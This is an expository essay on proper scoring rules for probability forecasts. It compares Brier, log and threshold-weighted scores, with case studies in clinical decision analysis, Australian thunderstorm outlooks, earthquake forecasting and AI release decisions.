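For example, suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. With the Brier score, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is higher than the zero for a deliberate mistake. With the log score, the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so a deliberate mistake gets the higher reward. In Tan and colleagues' hardest group of reading questions, accuracy was 21.0% when they rewarded only correctness, 20.3% when they added the Brier score, and 2.0% when they added the log score.

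Tan and colleagues also varied how the reward's weight changes across thresholds. If the weight falls as the threshold rises, the reward penalizes overstating a probability by ten points less than understating it by ten, and the reverse is true if the weight rises. Across three small models, rewards with more weight at low thresholds generally produced more overconfidence. The exception was a model that often failed to give its answer in the required format.

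*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the threshold theorem directly. It models users who each accept an answer only above a certain confidence, and averages their rewards. One version of the average uses the Brier score's equal weights, and another uses the log score's weights, cut off near 0 and 1.

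## Case studies in medicine, weather and earthquake forecasting

Doctors, emergency services and civil authorities often act on risks far below 50%, and they may know roughly how high a risk must be before they act. Researchers can then use these thresholds to check whether a standard score ranks forecasts as these users would. The Brier score sometimes ranks them differently, because most of its weight falls on thresholds these users would never apply.

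### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers often compare diagnostic tests and risk models by their net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis. The method starts from the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment, which is the decision threshold θ of the cost-loss model. If a test leads to TP correct treatments and FP unnecessary ones among n patients, its net benefit is

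TP/n − (FP/n) × θ/(1 − θ).

At a threshold of 5%, missing the disease is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so 19 unnecessary treatments cancel the benefit of one correct treatment. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It also shows the two options that need no test, treating everyone and treating no one.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that net benefit equals π − s(θ)/(1 − θ), where π is the share of patients with the disease and s(θ) is the average elementary score at threshold θ. The two measures therefore rank tests in the same order at any single threshold, and a decision curve is a Murphy diagram turned upside down and rescaled.

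*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on statistical tests for net benefit, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One had better discrimination (an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor cannot tell from these two facts which model to use, but net benefit combines discrimination and calibration by evaluating the treatment decisions each model would lead to.

### The objection to the Brier score

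*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that the wrong test can have the better Brier score. In its main example, a surgeon must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing them is relatively harmless, but leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence, so the surgeon would remove them even at a low probability of spread.

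Two tests are available. The sensitive test detects 95% of the patients whose cancer has spread but clears only 50% of the others. The specific test detects 50% and clears 95%. The table compares both tests with the two default options and with two risk models that have the same discrimination but err in opposite directions. Higher net benefit is better.

| Option | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
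|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score, but the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at threshold probabilities of 5% and 10%. The Brier score also ranks treating no one above treating everyone, and the model that underestimates risk above the one that overestimates it. A surgeon who is mainly worried about missing cancer would reverse all three rankings.

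The two tests' Murphy curves cross at a threshold of exactly 20%. The sensitive test is better at every threshold below 20%, and the specific test is better at every threshold above it. The Brier score puts 80% of its weight on thresholds above 20%, which no surgeon in this example would use.

Part of the specific test's low net benefit comes from reading its results as forecasts of 0 and 1. Among patients with a negative result, 11.6% still have cancer in their lymph nodes. A surgeon who knew this and had a threshold of 5% would operate on them too, which would raise the net benefit from 0.098 to 0.158, the same as for treating everyone. But the sensitive test would still be better at that threshold, and the specific test still has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139) when the results are converted into calibrated probabilities.

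Assel and colleagues still use the Brier score in the early stages of building models. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, describes it as a measure of how close predictions are to the true risks and says researchers should supplement it with measures of clinical usefulness. For example, if a patient's true risk is 10%, a prediction of 0% has a better expected Brier score than one of 25% (0.1 against 0.1125). But a doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 5% would treat this patient only on the 25% prediction.

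### Scoring only a plausible range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues accept that the full Brier score covers irrelevant thresholds, but they reply that an evaluator can simply leave those out. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, their clipped Brier score is

[average of (y − clip(p))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a),

where clip raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. The second average is what a perfect forecaster would score after clipping, so subtracting it gives that forecaster a score of zero.

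Suppose the range is 5% to 20%, the forecast is 70% and the event does not happen. Clipping changes the forecast to 20% and the outcome to 5%, so the score is (0.20² − 0.05²)/0.15 = 0.25. Every user in the range has a false alarm here. Their average elementary score is the average threshold, 0.125, and the clipped Brier score is twice that. (Flores and colleagues state that the formula gives the average itself, but their proof produces the factor of two. It does not affect rankings.)

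The clipped score is proper because it is still a weighted average of elementary scores, with equal weight inside the range and none outside. It is not strictly proper, because reports on the same side of the range lead to the same decision and get the same score. With a range of 5% to 20%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% has the same expected score for reporting 20%, 40% or 99%. A forecaster who believes it is 12% gets the best expected score only by reporting 12%.

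In the lymph-node example, the clipped scores over the range 5% to 20% are 0.118 for the sensitive test, 0.185 for the specific test, 0.200 for treating everyone and 0.350 for treating no one. The sensitive test now ranks first, as Assel and colleagues wanted. Treating everyone ranks below the specific test because it does badly near 20%. It would rank second if the range were 5% to 10%.

Flores and colleagues also simulated the risk models and found that the clipped score ranked almost everything in the same order as net benefit at 5%. This result is less reliable because the simulated models probably differ from the originals. In the simulation, the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates risk (0.17 against 0.15), but in the original study it has a better one. The scores for the two tests and the default options are unaffected because they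 follow directly from the formula.

An evaluator could instead average net benefit over the range, which would give slightly more weight to higher thresholds. The weight at a 20% threshold would be only 19% greater than at 5%. Flores and colleagues prefer the clipped Brier score because it holds the harm of untreated disease constant while the burden of treatment varies from patient to patient.

They also give a clipped log score. The choice between the Brier and log scores matters much less within a narrow range of thresholds than over all of them. From 1.66% to 3%, for instance, the largest weight the log score gives any threshold is only 1.8 times the smallest.

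### Breast cancer and the drug tamoxifen

That range comes from Flores and colleagues' case study. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose risk is high enough, but they set different thresholds. An older standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and other publications often use 2%.

Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions, a standard type of statistical model, and only one of them used breast density as a predictor. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers tuned one of these to a 2% threshold during training.

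| Model | AUC | Brier | Log | Brier, 1.66–3% | Log, 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The tuned model is clearly the worst on the full Brier and log scores, but within the range its losses are 18% and 20% lower than the other models'. Flores and colleagues report that it stays ahead if the limits of the range change moderately. As the range widens towards 0 to 100%, the model's large losses at higher thresholds eventually put it last.

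The other three models may be a weak comparison, however. The scores for the range are so small that they appear to be totals over its width of 1.34 percentage points, not divided by b − a. On that scale, giving tamoxifen to every woman would score at most 0.000624 on the Brier score and 0.0137 on the log score, which is better than all three models. These models probably put too many of the women who developed cancer below the treatment thresholds. The tuned model beats treating everyone on the log score and almost certainly on the Brier score, so it has some value, but part of its lead reflects how poorly the others suit this decision.

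Machine-learning papers rarely report proper scores such as the Brier and log scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to analyze 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers overall, and fewer than 5% at ICML, used proper scores. A check with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

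Accuracy reflects only a 50% threshold and AUC ignores calibration, so most of these papers give little information to someone who would act at a predicted probability of 2%.

### Thunderstorm forecasts in Australia

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology publishes thunderstorm outlooks for emergency services and other users in three categories. "Nil" means a chance below 9.5%, "possible" means 9.5% to 29.5%, and "likely" means anything higher. Loveday and colleagues, who work at the Bureau, used the two boundaries as decision thresholds. They built a score that gives both thresholds equal weight and ignores all others:

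| Outlook | No thunderstorm | Thunderstorm |
|---|---|---|
| Nil | 0 | 3.22 |
| Possible | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| Likely | 0.78 | 0 |

The score penalizes a storm after a "nil" outlook about four times as heavily as a "likely" outlook with no storm. Because a probability forecast always falls into one of the three categories, the score can be used to compare probabilities with outlooks that give only a category. The thresholds came from the Bureau's product, but the researchers chose the equal weights. They suggest that social scientists develop ways to ask users how much each threshold matters to them.

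Loveday and colleagues tested forecasts for the seas north of Australia during the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists produce the official forecasts by editing an automated system's output. For forecasts one day ahead, the official forecasts had the better Brier score, but the automated ones were better by about 0.003 on the two-threshold score. That difference is too small to show that the automated forecasts were better.

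The Murphy diagram shows how the editing affected users with different thresholds. When the outlook said "possible", meteorologists regularly lowered probabilities of 30% or more to just below 30% so that the two products would agree. This improved the forecasts for users with thresholds between 30% and 53%, because the automated probabilities were generally too high. But it made them worse for users with thresholds from 22% to just below 30%, who would now act on many forecasts of 28% or 29%. If the upper boundary had been 35% instead of 29.5%, the official forecasts would have scored better than the automated ones whatever weights the researchers gave the two thresholds.

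A newer automated system beat both older versions under both scores. On the two-threshold score, it also did about as well as the specialists who write the outlooks; the specialists' average loss was 0.001 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.017. An agency choosing between the two older versions would have to decide which thresholds matter, but adopting the newer system would avoid that choice.

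Some popular measures are not proper for probability forecasts. Meteorologists often use the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Loveday and colleagues simulated one forecaster who gave the true probabilities, one who halved them and one who doubled them. All three had the same maximum index, 0.214, although their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. The F1 score, common in machine learning, is closely related to this index. Assel and Vickers found that the F1 score was highest for a more specific cancer test when doctors would want a more sensitive one (*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, 2025).

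### Earthquakes with a chance of one in a thousand

Seismologists compare forecasts of much rarer events. They divide a region into cells and give the probability of at least one earthquake in each cell over a set period. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a true probability of 0.1% as its main example. That is close to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there.

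When an event's true probability is 0.1%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero ahead of any forecast above 0.2%, because zero is closer to the true probability in absolute terms. The log score gives the zero forecast an infinite expected loss. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

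The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests earthquake forecasts, has also used a third score, the parimutuel gambling score. It treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pool of bets. If p is one forecaster's probability and m is the average over all the forecasters, that forecaster's reward is p/m − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if it does not. Higher is better, and the forecasters' rewards always add up to zero. The score's inventors wanted it to handle missing forecasts and not be dominated by a few low-probability events.

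Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper when there are three or more forecasters. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The average is 0.133%, which is too high, so any forecaster below it expects to gain. The forecaster who says 0% is furthest below the average and has four times the expected reward of the one who gives the true probability. If the average were too low, the score would instead reward overestimates. A model chosen this way could lead to needless alarms or false reassurance.

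With only two forecasters, the gambling score is proper and, on average, ranks them the same way as the Brier score. But researchers can misuse it by comparing each model separately with a reference model and ranking the results. If the reference model gives a probability of 0.4% and the true probability is 0.1%, a model that forecasts zero has a higher expected score than one that forecasts the true probability. One published ranking of earthquake models for Italy used this method.

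Metaculus's peer score does not create this incentive, because an entrant's own forecast cannot change the average that Metaculus subtracts. In the gambling score, the average m that determines the reward includes each forecaster's own probability.

### How many observations each score needs

Serafini and colleagues allow for luck by putting a confidence interval around the difference between two models' scores and expressing no preference if the interval includes zero. They also derive the mean and variance of that difference, which can be used to calculate how many cells a comparison needs.

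The table shows how many cells it takes for a model's expected lead over a rival to reach two standard errors. The numbers in brackets are how many of those cells are expected to have earthquakes. The table assumes that the cells are independent, that each has a true earthquake probability of 0.1%, and that the model forecasts this probability for every cell.

| Rival's forecast | Brier score | Log score |
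|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16,000 (16) | 20,400 (20) |
| 0.05% | 63,900 (64) | 51,500 (51) |

The Brier score needs less data than the log score to detect a rival that doubles the true probability, but more to detect one that halves it. When each model gives a single probability for all cells, the winner depends on whether the observed frequency is above or below a cut-off between the two forecasts. If the true probability is 0.1% and the rival forecasts 0.2%, the cut-off is 0.150% for the Brier score and 0.144% for the log score. The Brier cut-off is further from the truth, so the observed frequency is less likely to cross it by chance. If the rival forecasts 0.05%, the log score's cut-off is further from the truth.

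Even with this many cells, the lead would be clear only about half the time. Real comparisons are harder to plan because the probability varies from cell to cell. Serafini and colleagues address that case with simulations based on a five-year forecast for Italy.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced two-year sentence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if evaluators look only at disasters that happened.

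Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each day. One forecaster predicts 1% every day and another predicts 90%. On the days when disaster strikes, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.98 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. Over all days, their expected scores are 0.0099 and 0.80, so the first forecaster is better overall.

Scoring rules can also disagree about forecasts of continuous quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values and compared three forecasters. The first made ideal use of a signal about each value, and the second knew only the overall distribution. The third, the "extremist", had the same signal as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their losses under the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

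| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | Log, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log, top 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution only | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best when the evaluator keeps only the highest 5% of outcomes. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. When the signal was strong enough, the ideal forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases alone.

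Giving disasters extra weight, instead of dropping all other cases, causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the loss by k whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is q then minimizes the expected loss by reporting kq/(kq + 1 − q). If disasters count ten times as much, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 53%. The weighted score is therefore improper, even if the original score was strictly proper.

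The solution is to weight thresholds instead of outcomes. For yes/no events, an evaluator who thinks misses are especially harmful can put more weight on low decision thresholds, as the clipped Brier score does for tamoxifen. The forecaster has no reason to exaggerate, because false alarms still count. For continuous quantities, the threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores only over cut-off values in the region of interest, such as dangerous wind speeds. In the table, it covers the same extreme region as the top 5% of outcomes but scores every case, and the extremist comes last again.

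Evaluators can also safely group cases by forecast, for example by checking how often disasters followed forecasts of 30%. This check includes the occasions when no disaster happened, which evaluators leave out if they select only the cases where one did.

Weighting scores toward extreme events does not necessarily make it easier to tell which forecaster is better. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct bell curve with a distribution that gives extreme values too much probability. Tests based on the ordinary log score identified the correct forecast about as well as tests that focused on the extremes. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the difference in their total log scores. The reason to weight extreme events is therefore that they matter more to users, since weighting may not make up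 for their rarity.

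## Choosing a score as a judgement about which errors matter

Choosing a proper scoring rule also means choosing how much weight to give each trade-off between false alarms and misses. For example, raising the weight at a threshold of 1% makes the score depend more on how well the forecasts serve people for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The theory of scoring doesn't determine how much those people should count, so the choice is partly a value judgement, even for an evaluator who adopts the usual score.

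### Why no default is neutral

The Brier score looks neutral because it gives every threshold the same weight, but whether weights are even depends on the scale. For a user with threshold θ, a miss is (1 − θ)/θ times as bad as a false alarm. Someone could just as reasonably want equal weight on every tenfold step in that ratio, and the log score provides this:

| Miss relative to false alarm | Thresholds | Brier weight | Log weight |
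|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times as bad | 9.1% to 50% | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 times | 0.99% to 9.1% | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 0.10% to 0.99% | 0.018 | 2.3 |

Each score is even on one scale and lopsided on the other, so evenness is no reason to prefer either.

A measure weights errors even when it doesn't state the weights. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits the statistician David Hand with showing that the AUC of a calibrated classifier is an average of cost-weighted errors, under a distribution of costs that the paper calls undesirable. Flores and colleagues find implicit weights in a related measure, the concordant partial AUC. Those weights depend on the forecasts, so an evaluator who uses it may weight errors differently for two forecasters.

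### How many users, and how much they could lose

Levinstein's weights combine the chance of facing a threshold with the stakes there, which are the loss from a false alarm plus the loss from a miss. In one of his examples, a person is equally likely to face either of two decisions, one with a threshold of 1/2 and stakes of 1, and the other with a threshold of 2/3 and stakes of 15. The second threshold therefore gets 15 times the weight.

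When a score serves many people, the number of users with each threshold replaces the chance of facing that threshold. The users' stakes also matter, so a very low threshold can be important even if hardly anyone has it. Evaluators sometimes dismiss such thresholds because they are rare. For example, 1,000 users might each have $1,000 at stake, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while one agency could spend $1 million to prevent a $10 billion disaster, which gives it a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and everyone relies on a forecast of 1 in a million, the 1,000 users together lose an expected 50 cents compared with relying on the true probability, and the agency loses an expected $9 million.

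Evaluators could use a survey to estimate how many users have each threshold, but the stakes are harder to estimate. A score that adds up losses across people has to compare one person's unnecessary evacuation with another's missed warning, but a threshold only shows how someone compares their own false alarms with their own misses.

### A rare catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 1 in 1,000. Forecaster E puts it at 1 in 1,000 and forecaster F at 1 in a million. The table compares the expected loss added by F's error with that added by a more ordinary error, saying 60% when the true chance is 50%.

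| Score | F's error | Saying 60% instead of 50% | Ordinary error relative to F's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0000010 | 0.010 | 10,000 times |
| Log | 0.0059 | 0.020 | 3.5 times |
| Spherical | 0.0000005 | 0.014 | 27,000 times |

All three scores rank E ahead of F on the catastrophe question. But they penalise F's error by different amounts, so they can rank the two forecasters differently once the evaluator averages over other questions. Suppose the test also includes questions about events with a true chance of 50%, for which E forecasts 60% and F forecasts 50%. If there are between 4 and 10,000 catastrophe questions for every 50% question, E has the better expected log score and F has the better expected Brier score.

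F misleads only users whose decision thresholds are between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The Brier score puts 0.1% of its weight on that range, while the log score puts as much weight on it as on the range from 50% to 99.9%.

The agency is one of the users F misleads. If it trusts E, it spends $1 million on prevention. If it trusts F, it does nothing and has an expected loss of $10 million. The Brier score barely reflects this difference.

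But the log score does not measure the agency's loss accurately either. If F had forecast 1 in 100 million, the agency would have lost no more, but F's extra log loss would have risen from 0.0059 to 0.0105. The usual protections against infinite log losses can also hide F's error. Clipping forecasts at 0.1%, as Turtel and colleagues did, makes E and F tie. *Forecast-Dojo*'s floor, which applies only to the probability of the actual outcome, puts F slightly ahead.

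### Releasing or halting an AI system

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system could face a similar choice. Halting a safe system is a false alarm, and releasing one that causes a catastrophe is a miss. If an unnecessary halt costs $100 million and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the threshold for halting is again 1 in 10,000. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a developer who trusts F accepts an expected loss of $1 billion to save $100 million. The developer should therefore not choose a forecaster by its average Brier score on ordinary news questions, because that score barely measures errors of this kind.

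Release decisions also violate the threshold theorem's assumption that the user's action does not change the chance of the event. Levinstein points out that your probability of getting a promotion differs from your probability of getting one if you bribe your boss. Similarly, the developer needs a forecast of the chance of a catastrophe if it releases the system. If it halts the release, nobody learns whether that forecast was a false alarm, so a forecaster whose warnings always lead to a halt never builds up a record of false alarms.

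The same choice arises on a smaller scale when AI agents estimate their own chance of completing a task. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends choosing the beta weights according to which errors matter more. Overconfidence can delay a handoff to a human, while underconfidence can lead to unnecessary interventions.

Lowering α relative to β puts less emphasis on overconfidence, not more as the paper says. It moves weight to low thresholds, where stopping a task that would have succeeded is the worse error. A developer worried about overconfidence should raise α. Beta (3, 1) penalises certainty of success before a failure three times as heavily as certainty of failure before a success.

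### Arguments for the log score

Since Good proposed the log score, its supporters have added arguments about evaluation. Bickel reports Winkler's argument that only the log score agrees with the Bayesian method of weighing evidence between experts. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks A and B are equally likely to have given the true probabilities in the ten-question example. A's forecasts gave the ten outcomes a joint probability of 0.0063, and B's gave them 0.0211. After seeing the outcomes, the evaluator should favour B by about 3.4 to 1, and the logarithm of that ratio equals the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores.

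This is a good reason to use the log score to decide which of two forecasters has the true probabilities, if one of them does. When both are wrong, which Patton considers the normal situation, the forecaster with the better log score may be the worse choice for a particular user.

Betting gives the log score a practical meaning. When two Kelly bettors face the same prices without fees, each outcome multiplies the ratio of their fortunes by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose E and F start with equal money and bet on 1,000 separate possible catastrophes like the one above. If exactly one happens, E finishes with about 370 times as much money as F. If none happens, F finishes with 2.7 times as much as E. A Kelly bettor who gives zero probability to something that happens loses everything, so the log score's infinite penalty makes sense.

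*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) used a simulation to test the link between betting and decision thresholds. It measured how far a simple average of forecasts fell short of an all-knowing oracle, first from betting results and then from losses at every threshold, weighted as in the log score. Both methods gave 0.0891 bits per round, which means that the fortune of a bettor who uses the average falls about 6% further behind the oracle's each round.

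The betting argument applies to people whose gains and losses compound and who could be ruined. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not in that position, and neither is an agency that can absorb an occasional loss.

Bickel's argument concerns forecasters who are paid according to their scores. A risk-averse forecaster may hedge to avoid a very bad score. In 1971, Murphy and Winkler described a case in which a forecaster who believed an event was 90% likely would do best under the quadratic score (the Brier score written as a reward) by reporting about 64%. Assuming exponential utility, a standard form of risk aversion, Bickel found that such distortions were often small, and in many situations smallest under the log score. Machete replies that people's utility need not take that form or depend on the score at all. Bickel's argument is about getting honest reports, not about which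 errors harm users.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends the log score by proving, under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs, that no other proper score depends only on the probability given to the true outcome. The argument, like Du's similar one, does not apply to yes/no questions.

### Arguments for the Brier score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that four requirements together single out the Brier score, apart from changes of scale. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, summarizes them:

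1. The order in which the outcomes are listed does not matter.
2. Adding an outcome with zero probability does not change the score.
3. The score is strictly proper.
4. Saying p when the truth is q adds the same expected loss as saying q when the truth is p.

The log score fails the fourth requirement. F's error, forecasting 1 in a million when the true probability is 1 in 1,000, adds 0.0059 to the expected log score, while the reverse error adds 0.0010.

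For yes/no events, the fourth requirement is equivalent to equal weights, so Selten's proof does not give an independent reason for them. Forecasting p when the truth is q misleads the same users as forecasting q when the truth is p: those with thresholds between p and q. Among these users, those with the lowest thresholds lose most if the truth is the higher number, and those with the highest thresholds lose most if it is the lower. The total losses from the two errors match for every pair of probabilities only if the weight is the same at every threshold.

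Symmetry may be reasonable for Selten's purpose, which was to compare scientific theories when nobody knows which is true. It does not suit the agency, because trusting F when E is right costs an expected $9 million more than trusting E, while trusting E when F is right costs only $990,000 more than trusting F.

Friedman argued for a related requirement, that a score should reward forecasts that are closer to the truth by some measure of distance. The Brier and spherical scores satisfy it. Bickel notes Nau's objection that this requirement is difficult to justify. Which forecast is closer also depends on how one measures distance. F is only 0.1 percentage points from the truth, but in log odds, F is further off than someone who says 99% when the truth is 50%.

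Selten's objection to unlimited penalties is more persuasive, and Levinstein's house fire example supports it. But an evaluator can limit the penalty without accepting the Brier score's equal weights. Under the beta (1/2, 1/2) score, the worst possible loss is 1.57, and saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds about 250 times as much expected loss as F's error. The ratio is 10,000 under the Brier score and 3.5 under the log score.

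### Accuracy as an end in itself

Some philosophers think that a score should measure only accuracy. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argues that a rational person should aim for degrees of belief that are as close to the truth as possible, whatever the practical consequences.

Joyce introduces the idea with a game devised by de Finetti and Savage. A player receives a dollar, states a probability for a claim and another for its opposite, and pays back the average squared error in dollars. Someone who says 60% and 20% pays 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Saying 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%, would cost 9 or 49 cents, a penny less either way. Joyce then replaces the money with accuracy. He proves that, for any measure of accuracy meeting certain conditions, beliefs that break the laws of probability are less accurate than some alternative,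 whatever turns out to be true.

Levinstein sees two difficulties with purely epistemic approaches. One is explaining why only proper scores count as measures of accuracy, since absolute error seems just as natural. Suppose someone will draw one ball from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of zero has a total absolute error of 1, while giving each a third has a total of 4/3, so absolute error favours the absurd answer. A proper score avoids this, but Levinstein doubts that accuracy alone can explain why a score must be proper.

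The other difficulty is choosing among the proper scores. Levinstein proposes choosing the one that reflects the decisions a person expects to face. He does not rule out choosing on purely epistemic grounds, and he notes that philosophers who think one score is correct for everyone usually favour the Brier score.

Even someone who cares only about accuracy needs a particular score to decide what evidence to collect. In Levinstein's example, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that her baseball team won. She can find out who pitched, which would move her probability to 75% or 25%. Or she can consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise gives her no information.

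| Expected loss afterwards | Who pitched | 20% chance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| Log | 0.562 | 0.555 |

Alice should find out who pitched if she uses the Brier score, and try the other source if she uses the log score. Wanting to be accurate is not enough to determine which she should do. People usually consult forecasters to help them make decisions, so Levinstein's practical approach is the better guide for choosing among them, whatever the right account of belief is.

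### Naming one score or showing every threshold

Patton's remedy is to announce the exact score in advance. This is stricter than Gneiting's earlier advice, which also let evaluators name only the quantity they wanted forecast, such as the average. Patton also warns that averaging results over several scores can hide a forecaster's real advantage under one of them.

An evaluator could derive the score from the decision. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes 2011 work by Johnstone and colleagues that builds scores from a decision-maker's utility function. The paper also notes that research on choosing among proper scores is very sparse compared with research on what makes a score proper.

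A publicly announced score can still reflect a poor judgement about which errors matter. If a forecasting team knows that only the Brier score counts, it has almost no reason to spend time distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Many users may also have no single score to announce. Barendse and Patton (2022) address this with tests that compare forecasts over a range of scores. In simulations, their tests worked well with realistic amounts of data, while existing methods became unreliable as the number of scores grew.

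Ehm and colleagues' Murphy diagrams let readers choose the threshold. This suits evaluators who publish for many different users, but the scale of the diagram can hide important differences. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, the thresholds at which E beats F occupy only a tenth of a millimetre. An evaluator concerned with rare catastrophes should therefore plot the thresholds on a log-odds scale, which gives each tenfold change in the odds the same width.

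### Serving users whose thresholds are unknown

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) looks for forecasts that serve every user at once. It measures a user's regret, which is how much more the user loses by following the forecaster than by following someone who always states the event's overall frequency.

A good score under one rule does not guarantee low regret for every user. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who says only 0 or 100% is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a user with a threshold of 10% loses 0.10 per question by following the forecaster and only 0.05 by following the constant 50%. The forecaster's misses are rare, but each does this user nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single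 bounded score can rule out such cases.

They therefore define a forecaster's U-calibration error as the highest total regret under any proper score whose values lie between −1 and 1. An evaluator can estimate it to within a factor of two by checking one threshold at a time. For any user with losses in that range, regret is at most four times the total calibration error, so good calibration limits regret for all of these users. But low regret does not require good calibration. Suppose each forecast differs from 50% by a tiny, unique amount in the direction of the right answer. The forecaster then seems badly calibrated because no two forecasts are the same, although no user is worse off than if every forecast were 50%.

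Aiming for low regret directly is also easier than aiming for calibration. The paper gives a method whose expected U-calibration error grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, even in the worst case, a rate that no method can achieve for calibration error.

However, U-calibration does not identify the best forecaster. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency has a U-calibration error of zero, the same as one who predicts every event perfectly.

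It also involves a judgement about stakes, because it places the same limit on every user's losses. Suppose exactly 0.1% of events happen and F says 1 in a million each time. F's error is 0.002 per question by Kleinberg and colleagues' simpler threshold-by-threshold measure. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen half the time has an error of 0.2, which counts as a hundred times as serious. An agency with far more at stake than other users would disagree with that weighting. The log score falls outside the definition because its losses have no limit.

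### Stakes that differ between questions

Using a single weight function for every question means assuming that each question has the same mix of users and stakes. Levinstein lets each question have its own score. People are much more likely to act on a forecast of rain than on the probability that the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so the rain forecast should count for more.

An evaluator can multiply a question's score by its stakes and still reward honesty, as long as the multiplier is fixed before the outcome is known. The catastrophe question would need a multiplier of about 10,000 for F's error to add as much to the Brier score as forecasting 60% on an ordinary question whose true probability is 50%.

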